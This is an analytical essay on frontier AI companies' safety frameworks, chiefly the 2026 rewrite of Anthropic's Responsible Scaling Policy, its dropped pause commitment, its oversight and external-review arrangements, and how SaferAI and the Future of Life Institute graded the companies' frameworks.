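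OpenAI's version adds the useful condition that the company must remain safer than the rival, but how much this helps depends on the rival. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 of 100 attempts at misuse and the rival's stop 50. OpenAI would still be more protective if it stopped only 60, even though eight times as many attempts would succeed on its model. It would have to argue that this hardly changes the overall risk because the extra attackers could have used the rival's model anyway. That may be true if the two models are equally capable, but it is much less plausible if OpenAI's is more capable.

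### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic rewrote its whole policy in February 2026. In version 3.0, it said it had been a mistake to promise to reduce its own models' risk to acceptable levels whatever other developers did, because society faces the combined risk from all developers. It argued that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others continued with weak ones, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the one that paused could no longer do leading safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

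Anthropic therefore separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. The two are similar for known types of chemical and biological weapons, where Anthropic planned to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections and expected to meet the industry standard too. They differ much more for models that could automate the work of top research teams. Anthropic recommended that developers of these models make a strong argument that even the most powerful states could not use or steal them to cause a catastrophe, which would probably require about RAND's security level 4. Its own plans were to do ambitious security research, keep complete records of its AI development, and attack its own safeguards internally. It wrote that it could not by itself guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

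Anthropic publishes its plans as goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and grades its own progress. The goals are not hard commitments, though the company promises to try not to lower a goal simply because it can't reach it. Anthropic stopped listing specific controls for future levels, which it had found too rigid, and recommended that developers instead argue that their systems are safe. In this respect, version 3.0 of its policy relies even more on safety cases than version 2.0 did.

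Two commitments to delay remain, in an appendix about competitors. Both concern "highly capable" models, which could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. This duty ends when it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
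- If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make strong arguments of this kind, it will delay until its own risk reduction is at least as good as theirs.

The appendix also covers the case where a rival introduces a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic would then make a significant effort to match it, but would not necessarily delay.

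Suppose that three companies have highly capable models at about the same time, and one of them has poor safeguards. Neither duty to delay applies, because Anthropic isn't in the lead and one of its competitors is careless. This situation worried the drafters most, and it is probably the most likely one in a close race. Earlier versions required Anthropic to pause unless it could use an exception, whereas version 3.0 lets it continue unless one of two rather favourable situations arises.

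If Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high and relies partly on a marginal risk argument to justify continuing, its Risk Report must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain the benefits of going ahead, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the report. Anthropic also promised to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total risk. This preserves some of the candour of ARC Evals' 2023 clause, but that clause would have required the company to tell governments that its scaling was unsafe, and a Risk Report can be much milder.

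### Karnofsky's reasons

Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0 and had argued for the change for about a year. Speaking for himself, he wrote that he had never expected scaling policies to cause a long voluntary pause, and that he had wanted them to make companies work urgently on safeguards. He conceded that the old policy seemed to promise that Anthropic would pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression.

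Karnofsky thought the promise would soon become impossible to keep in any useful way. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years its models would pass thresholds that, as he understood them, required protecting the weights from state-backed thieves. He saw no way to do this in time without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the models so severely that it amounted to a pause. RAND had concluded that its highest security level was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

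Karnofsky also said that the promise put him under great pressure to find that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant abilities or that its safeguards were on track. If staff concluded that a model had passed one of these thresholds, the company would have to stop, at enormous cost and, in his view, for little public benefit. He did not think the pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements, but he wanted to remove it.

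This testimony is valuable because outsiders could previously only suspect such pressure, but it supports more than one remedy. A stated risk limit would create the same pressure, which is why Koessler and colleagues wanted outside assessors and regulators to check the estimates. Karnofsky's solution was to reduce the consequences of an unwelcome finding, which may make findings more honest but also makes them matter less.

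He doubted that a pause would alert the world. He saw a potentially vast grey zone in which a company can no longer show that the risk is low but cannot yet convince others that it is high. A company that paused in this zone might seem to be raising a false alarm, and some competitors would treat the pause as an opportunity. The grey zone is also a problem for ARC Evals' clause, because a company could use the clause only after concluding that the risk was unacceptably high, and it might never have clear enough evidence to reach that conclusion.

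Karnofsky's evidence for the new approach came from ASL-3. He believed that the policy had made Anthropic's models harder to jailbreak on certain dangerous topics, because many teams had to cooperate on a public goal that their leaders supported. In his experience, the embarrassment of missing such a goal motivated people more than the threat of a pause did. He was less sure about security, where the focus on protecting weights may have drawn effort away from duller but broader improvements. He was judging his own employer's policy, and there is no way to test whether the teams would have worked as hard in 2025 without the threat of a pause.

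### Whether the change confirmed the warning of 2023

Campos had warned that a developer with an exception for reckless rivals has not really committed itself to anything. The history of Anthropic's policy largely supports his warning, even though he had welcomed its first exception as the weaker one. In 2023 the policy allowed looser rules only in the face of a rogue state and an imminent global catastrophe. The 2024 version allowed them if a competitor was careless, and by 2026 the policy no longer included a general duty to pause. Anthropic removed that duty before the situation it feared had arisen. Karnofsky now believes that no leading AI company would pause for long, on its own, because of such a policy. Campos had said much the same to people recommending these policies to governments.

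The promise had also mattered politically. Hubinger had defended scaling policies in 2023 as a better kind of pause, and Anthropic had committed to managing its finances so that it could afford one. People who chose to support these policies over a stricter law were relying on a promise that lasted less than two and a half years. Karnofsky replied that he had always seen the first policy as a draft, and that people had treated it as sacred. But Anthropic had called it a public commitment, and readers could hardly be expected to know which parts were provisional.

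However, a promise to pause alone is worth keeping only if the pause makes people safer. Suppose three developers each pose a 1% risk of catastrophe per year, for a total of about 3%. If one pauses and nothing else changes, the total falls to about 2%. If its customers and researchers move to the other two and raise the risk from each to 1.6%, the total rises to about 3.2%. The pause reduces the total only if the risk from each of the other two stays below about 1.5%. The case for version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy depends on the real figures, which Anthropic did not estimate. It also assumes that a company that continues developing AI will use its position to make AI safer, which every competitor can claim about itself.

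Campos had also proposed a second document with sufficient measures that a company would follow if all its large competitors did too. Version 3.0 follows this design fairly closely, with Anthropic's recommendations for the industry and its commitment to match competitors if they all have strong safeguards. Anthropic did not adopt his demand for a stated risk limit, so readers still can't tell how much risk a "strong argument" would leave.

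A stated limit would have shown how much more risk the company was accepting by breaking its promise. If Anthropic had to raise its limit from a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 to keep up with competitors, the public would know that it was accepting ten times the risk. The limit would not have preserved the promise, because a company that had set one would have faced the same competitors.

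The change could still set a bad example. Other companies might conclude that they can drop a safety commitment as soon as it becomes hard to keep, and legislators might dismiss the industry recommendations as insincere, since even Anthropic won't follow them alone. Karnofsky took both worries seriously, but answered that legislators would also learn that companies cannot keep the risk low without regulation, which was better than relying on promises nobody would keep. He considered leaving the old policy in place until Anthropic actually needed the exception, but thought that staff could not work towards two incompatible sets of goals, and that abandoning the promise at the last moment would set a worse example. Waiting would have given outsiders more information, because Anthropic would have had to name the rival, the missing safeguards and the danger that justified the exception.

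## Who checks a framework, and how frameworks have scored

The bakery owner sets her own limit, buys the tongs and reads the laboratory's results, so if she ignored a bad result, nobody else would know. Dangerous industries try to prevent this by dividing the work. A named person answers for each risk, and someone else is entitled to challenge that person's decisions. The board of directors oversees both, and auditors who had no part in the decisions check whether the safeguards work. The company also reports to the people it puts at risk. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that such independent oversight can keep commercial pressure from overriding safety, but they found little of it in the frameworks of twelve AI companies.

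### Who decides at Anthropic

Anthropic had a named officer from the start. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, it kept the post in the versions that followed. The rest of its arrangements changed more:

| | Version 1.0 (September 2023) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Officer | Reports to the board every quarter | Approves Risk Reports and release plans together with the chief executive |
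| Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Receive test results promptly | Receive each Risk Report after its approval; must approve it themselves if a marginal risk argument plays a major role |
| Public | Sees test results after release, where possible | Sees a Risk Report every three to six months, with every redaction disclosed |
| Outsiders | Anthropic suggests outside checks for ASL-4 | They review procedures yearly, and Risk Reports in some cases |

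Risk managers call the people who make decisions the first line, and those who advise and challenge them the second line. Stelling and colleagues could not tell from version 2.2 which line the Responsible Scaling Officer belonged to. The duties listed in version 3.4 place the officer in both. The officer approves releases, interprets the policy, proposes changes to it and receives complaints that the company has broken it. An employee who thinks the officer interpreted a rule too generously would therefore be complaining to the officer.

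Anthropic's staff can report a suspected violation anonymously to a choice of executives, at least one of whom does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic also shows the unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 employees, who could notice if the public version left out something important. Its contracts must not stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

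As under version 2.0, the board and the Trust learn of ordinary decisions only after the chief executive and the officer have made them. The board can presumably still object, since it governs the company, but the policy does not require its approval in these cases.

### The external review of Risk Reports

Version 3.0 introduced external review, in which outsiders read a nearly complete Risk Report and publish their opinion of it. Anthropic describes this as an experiment, because no well-established organisations or procedures exist for it. In version 3.4 a review is compulsory only if both of these conditions hold:

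- Anthropic has concluded that a model in the report is "highly capable". This means that the model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress.
- The public version leaves out so much that a reader could not judge whether to agree with its conclusions. The officer, the chief executive, the board and the Trust can each make this finding.

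A model that helps a novice make a biological weapon could fall far short of the first condition. Anthropic could then redact its report heavily without having to consult an outsider. In April 2026, however, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request an external review of Risk Reports and to approve the choice of reviewers. Such a review may be private.

The rules on who may review are fairly strict. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also may not have family or romantic ties to anyone at the company. Anthropic also wants to avoid teams whose success depends entirely on continued work with AI companies, since they would have a reason to soften their criticism. Reviewers must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints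 about how Anthropic treated them. They also judge whether the redactions were justified, which is useful because nobody else outside the company can compare the redacted and unredacted versions.

The external review comes late, which is a weakness. Anthropic sends the report to the reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. By the time the reviewers receive the report, the chief executive and the officer have already approved it, and it mainly covers models that customers are already using. An outsider's objection could therefore appear more than five weeks after the decision, though it might still lead to better safeguards or change the next decision. Anthropic hopes to move the review to before the board reads the report, and may later require this.

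About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures. This is a real but limited check. In the bakery example, it would be like an inspector confirming that the owner sent a bun to the laboratory every month without asking what the laboratory found.

### Outside checks in pledges and in law

Evaluators who work inside a company could raise objections before it makes a decision. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this, the news agency ANI reported. Both pledges are voluntary. An embedded evaluator who can see a model during training, publish a disagreement and keep the job afterwards is a much stronger check than one who can only advise.

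California's SB 53, which is in force, requires large developers to publish a framework. Stelling and colleagues note that the state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A promise that a company "may consider" a pause is hard to violate, so the fines also give companies a reason to promise less. In the European Union, developers that sign the Code of Practice must submit their frameworks to the AI Office.

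Outsiders can read a company's published promises, but they need an audit to find out whether the company keeps them. Illinois's SB 315 requires audits. In July, the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, listed SB 315 among state laws "either already in force or set to take effect". New York's RAISE Act, also on the list, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

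### How SaferAI grades the frameworks

SaferAI based its first ratings of AI companies, published in October 2024, on every public document it could find, including research papers and system cards. Since then it has graded only the frameworks, because a framework is a standing commitment, while a system card describes what a company did once. Large companies also publish far more, which could have raised their scores in the first ratings.

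In July 2025 SaferAI released ratings on 65 criteria, as Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported. Anthropic came first with 35%, and SaferAI rated no company better than "weak". Anthropic and Google DeepMind both scored lower than in 2024. Their risk management had not necessarily got worse, since SaferAI was by then judging them on fewer documents.

Stelling and colleagues set out the full method and revised scores. They graded the twelve companies that had published frameworks after promising to do so at the Seoul summit. For Anthropic, they graded version 2.2 of its policy. The 65 criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total. Each criterion receives 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%, with firm promises scoring higher than vague ones and 0% meaning that the company does not mention the matter.

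| | Anthropic | OpenAI | G42 | Meta | Google DeepMind | Cohere (lowest) | Median of all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | 26% | 32% | 17% | 23% | 22% | 7% | 16% |
| Analysis and evaluation | 21% | 28% | 18% | 27% | 21% | 5% | 17% |
| Treatment | 41% | 38% | 24% | 20% | 27% | 12% | 21% |
| Governance | 49% | 35% | 38% | 15% | 11% | 7% | 20% |
| Overall | 34% | 33% | 24% | 21% | 20% | 8% | 18% |

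The most common strength was a procedure for deciding whether to develop or release a model, for which nine companies scored at least 50%. Anthropic scored 100% for saying how often it would test, in both months and computing power. OpenAI scored 90% each for a board committee on safety and for its Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. OpenAI's leaders can decide without the group, though the board can reverse their decision.

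The scores for challenge and audit were much lower. Nine of the twelve companies scored 0% for having a senior executive in charge of risk, and most did not mention internal audit. G42, an Emirati technology company, scored highest on external audit, with 90% for promising one every year. All twelve scored 0% for letting outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. None scored above 10% for having a process to discover new kinds of risk, or for setting a numerical standard that a released model's safeguards must meet, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks.

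Stelling and colleagues also scored a hypothetical company that adopted the best provision any of the twelve had written for each criterion. Its overall score would be 54% according to their summary but 51% according to their results section. The difference comes from the company's score for analysis and evaluation, which they give as 39% in one place and 28% in another. The 39% is more plausible, because 28% is OpenAI's own score and OpenAI did not write the best provision for every criterion. Either way, a company could roughly triple the median score by adopting only existing provisions.

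Copying competitors would raise scores most in governance, where the imaginary company would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%. This is presumably because banks and nuclear operators have long used risk committees and auditors. Copying would help less with risk analysis, because a company can't copy a good way to estimate the likelihood of an AI catastrophe if no competitor has one.

### From a sentence to a percentage

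One criterion asks whether a company has described its risk tolerance, "the maximum amount of risk the company is willing to accept", for every kind of risk it covers. A description in words is enough, and it can take the form of a scenario. The graders looked for a passage that did this and compared it with the checklist:

- Meta lists catastrophic outcomes that it "must strive to prevent" for each kind of risk, such as widespread economic damage from fraud and scams. It scored 75%.
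- xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gives figures for misuse: more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain attacks. It has nothing similar for loss of control, and scored 50%.
- Google DeepMind refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the terms, and explicitly sets no acceptance criteria for misalignment. It scored 10%.

Another criterion requires a tolerance that combines severity with probability. Meta and OpenAI each scored only 10% on it, and no company scored higher. Companies also scored almost nothing for explaining how they chose a tolerance. After weighting, Meta scored 22% for setting a risk tolerance, the highest of the twelve companies. This counts towards its 27% for analysis and evaluation, which has a weight of one quarter in the overall score.

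Meta's 75% seems generous. A list of outcomes to prevent describes how bad an event would be, but the criterion requires a maximum amount of risk, and Meta does not say what likelihood it would accept. Another grader could reasonably have given 25%. If all 65 criteria counted equally, this would lower Meta's overall score by 50 ÷ 65, or about 0.8 percentage points, and Meta leads Google DeepMind by only one point. Because Stelling and colleagues published the passages and reasons behind all 780 scores, anyone can check other criteria in the same way.

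Their procedure does not show how often two graders would have disagreed. One researcher first assessed governance and another assessed the other three dimensions. Two colleagues then reviewed all the scores, and the team continued until disagreements were "minimal". This should catch careless mistakes and inconsistent treatment of different companies. But reviewers who see an existing score tend to stay close to it, much as experts do after hearing each other's estimates. It would have been a better test to have two graders score the companies separately.

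### How far to trust the ranking

The ranking of the top companies depends on how the dimensions are weighted. Governance, which counts for a quarter of the total, is Anthropic's best dimension by far. Without it, OpenAI would average 32.7% and Anthropic 29.3%, and G42 would fall from third place to fifth. OpenAI would take the lead if governance counted for less than about 19% of the total and the other three dimensions shared the rest equally. Both 25% and 15% are defensible weights for governance.

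The order of the first two companies is uncertain even with the published weights. The main table gives OpenAI 35% for governance, but elsewhere in the paper the figure is 39%. With 39%, its overall score would be:

(32 + 28 + 38 + 39) ÷ 4 = 34.25%

The same calculation gives Anthropic an identical score. The two are well ahead of everyone else, but the scores do not show that either one is better.

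A more basic objection is that the critics chose the criteria. Campos and his co-authors all worked at SaferAI, and their criteria come from the framework he and SaferAI proposed in February 2025. A company that rejects numerical risk tolerances will lose marks however carefully it manages risk in other ways. The low totals therefore do not independently confirm his 2023 criticism. Campos and his colleagues drew on practice in other industries, and say that many of their criteria had broad support in an earlier survey of experts. They also call the benchmark aspirational and accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

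SaferAI also helped to write G42's framework, as the paper discloses. A company that takes SaferAI's advice will include more of what SaferAI's criteria reward, so G42 could have scored well without lenient grading. But its third place is weak evidence of how it compares with companies that didn't have this help. It may also be easier for G42 to promise strict measures, because it develops less capable models and is less likely to have to carry those measures out. For 24 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five that the paper treats as leading developers.

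The scores also measure what companies write, not what they do. xAI had promised to share test results but released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which a developer would normally publish them. A company with good internal practices can score badly if its document is thin, and a precisely defined threshold can still be far too high. The grading scale blurs the difference between documents and practice because its higher levels refer to how thorough "implementation" appears to be. Semafor reported that 100% meant exemplary implementation, although the graders had seen only the documents.

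A document can still reveal a change that a company would rather not advertise. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments and dropped its promise to have outsiders attack its safeguards. In September 2025, Google DeepMind replaced three named internal councils that had a role in its decisions with an "appropriate governance function". It also removed an example figure, a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress, from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Stelling and colleagues lowered scores for these changes. They add that a company might have improved its internal practice at the same time, but outsiders can't tell without published reasons.

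### What other reviewers found

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025) reviewed five frameworks without scoring them. Collman, Rogero and Brewer wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, but they speak only for themselves. They found that no company stated how much residual risk it would accept or had a process for estimating probabilities. They also noted that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to prepare its finances for a pause, which no other company had made.

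Much of Collman and colleagues' criticism concerns how confident companies are in their risk assessments. Companies describe safeguards for models that "pose" a severe risk, but they mean models they have assessed as posing one, and a test can miss a capability. Collman and colleagues also find a gap in Anthropic's reasoning. The company promised to show that it had overlooked no substantial risk, but it excluded highly persuasive AI on the grounds that nobody understood it well enough. They would have accepted a supported claim that the risk from persuasion was below a certain percentage.

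They and SaferAI agree that the risk limit is missing, which anyone can verify by searching the five documents for a number. Their agreement is weaker evidence about how much the omission matters. They believe disaster is the most likely result if anyone builds superintelligence with today's understanding, and they expect honest risk estimates to make further development look reckless. A reader who thinks the danger is remote could accept their findings and be much less alarmed.

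Ziosi and colleagues' comparison with international standards, which SaferAI staff co-wrote, was more favourable to the companies. The website AI Lab Watch scores companies on their research and conduct as well as their frameworks. It gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead, which they attribute to its more explicit commitments. AI Lab Watch's broader assessment is probably the better guide to which company is safer, while Stelling and colleagues' narrower one is more useful for holding a company to its word.

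### Grades for the 2026 versions

According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026. The institute's own index from the same month covers nine companies and grades them on six subjects, one of which is safety frameworks. It uses evidence up to 3 June, including the first versions of Anthropic's rewritten policy. Seven outside experts from universities and nonprofits each graded the subjects closest to their expertise and decided how much each indicator should count. The institute then averaged the results.

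For safety frameworks, the panel gave Anthropic a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C-, xAI a D, and DeepSeek and Mistral an F. These grades sound much better than SaferAI's percentages, though the order of the first two companies is the same. The choice of scale alone can make the same document look mediocre or hopeless, because a C is an average grade while 34% is a failing mark almost everywhere.

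The panel is more independent of SaferAI than Stelling and colleagues are, but not completely. It graded frameworks on indicators SaferAI developed, using evidence SaferAI supplied. The experts could disagree about how good a provision was, but SaferAI had largely chosen which provisions they looked at. The institute also had to assume that companies' official statements were true.

Six months earlier, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) had given Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ each for their frameworks. Anthropic's grade rose to B- in the same half-year that it gave up its general promise to pause. The institute criticises this retreat and recommends that Anthropic reverse it. The panel may have thought that Risk Reports and external review made up for the loss, but it used no fixed weights, so readers can't see how it balanced the two. The rise was also only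 one step, and one member of the panel was new.

SaferAI's published criteria make it easier to see what changed in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 50%, the joint highest score, for its promise to stop if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0 would presumably score lower on this. But Anthropic now lets external reviewers publish their disagreements, a criterion on which all twelve companies had scored 0%. Version 3.0 would probably score no better on risk tolerance. The institute recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with numerical ones tied to risk.
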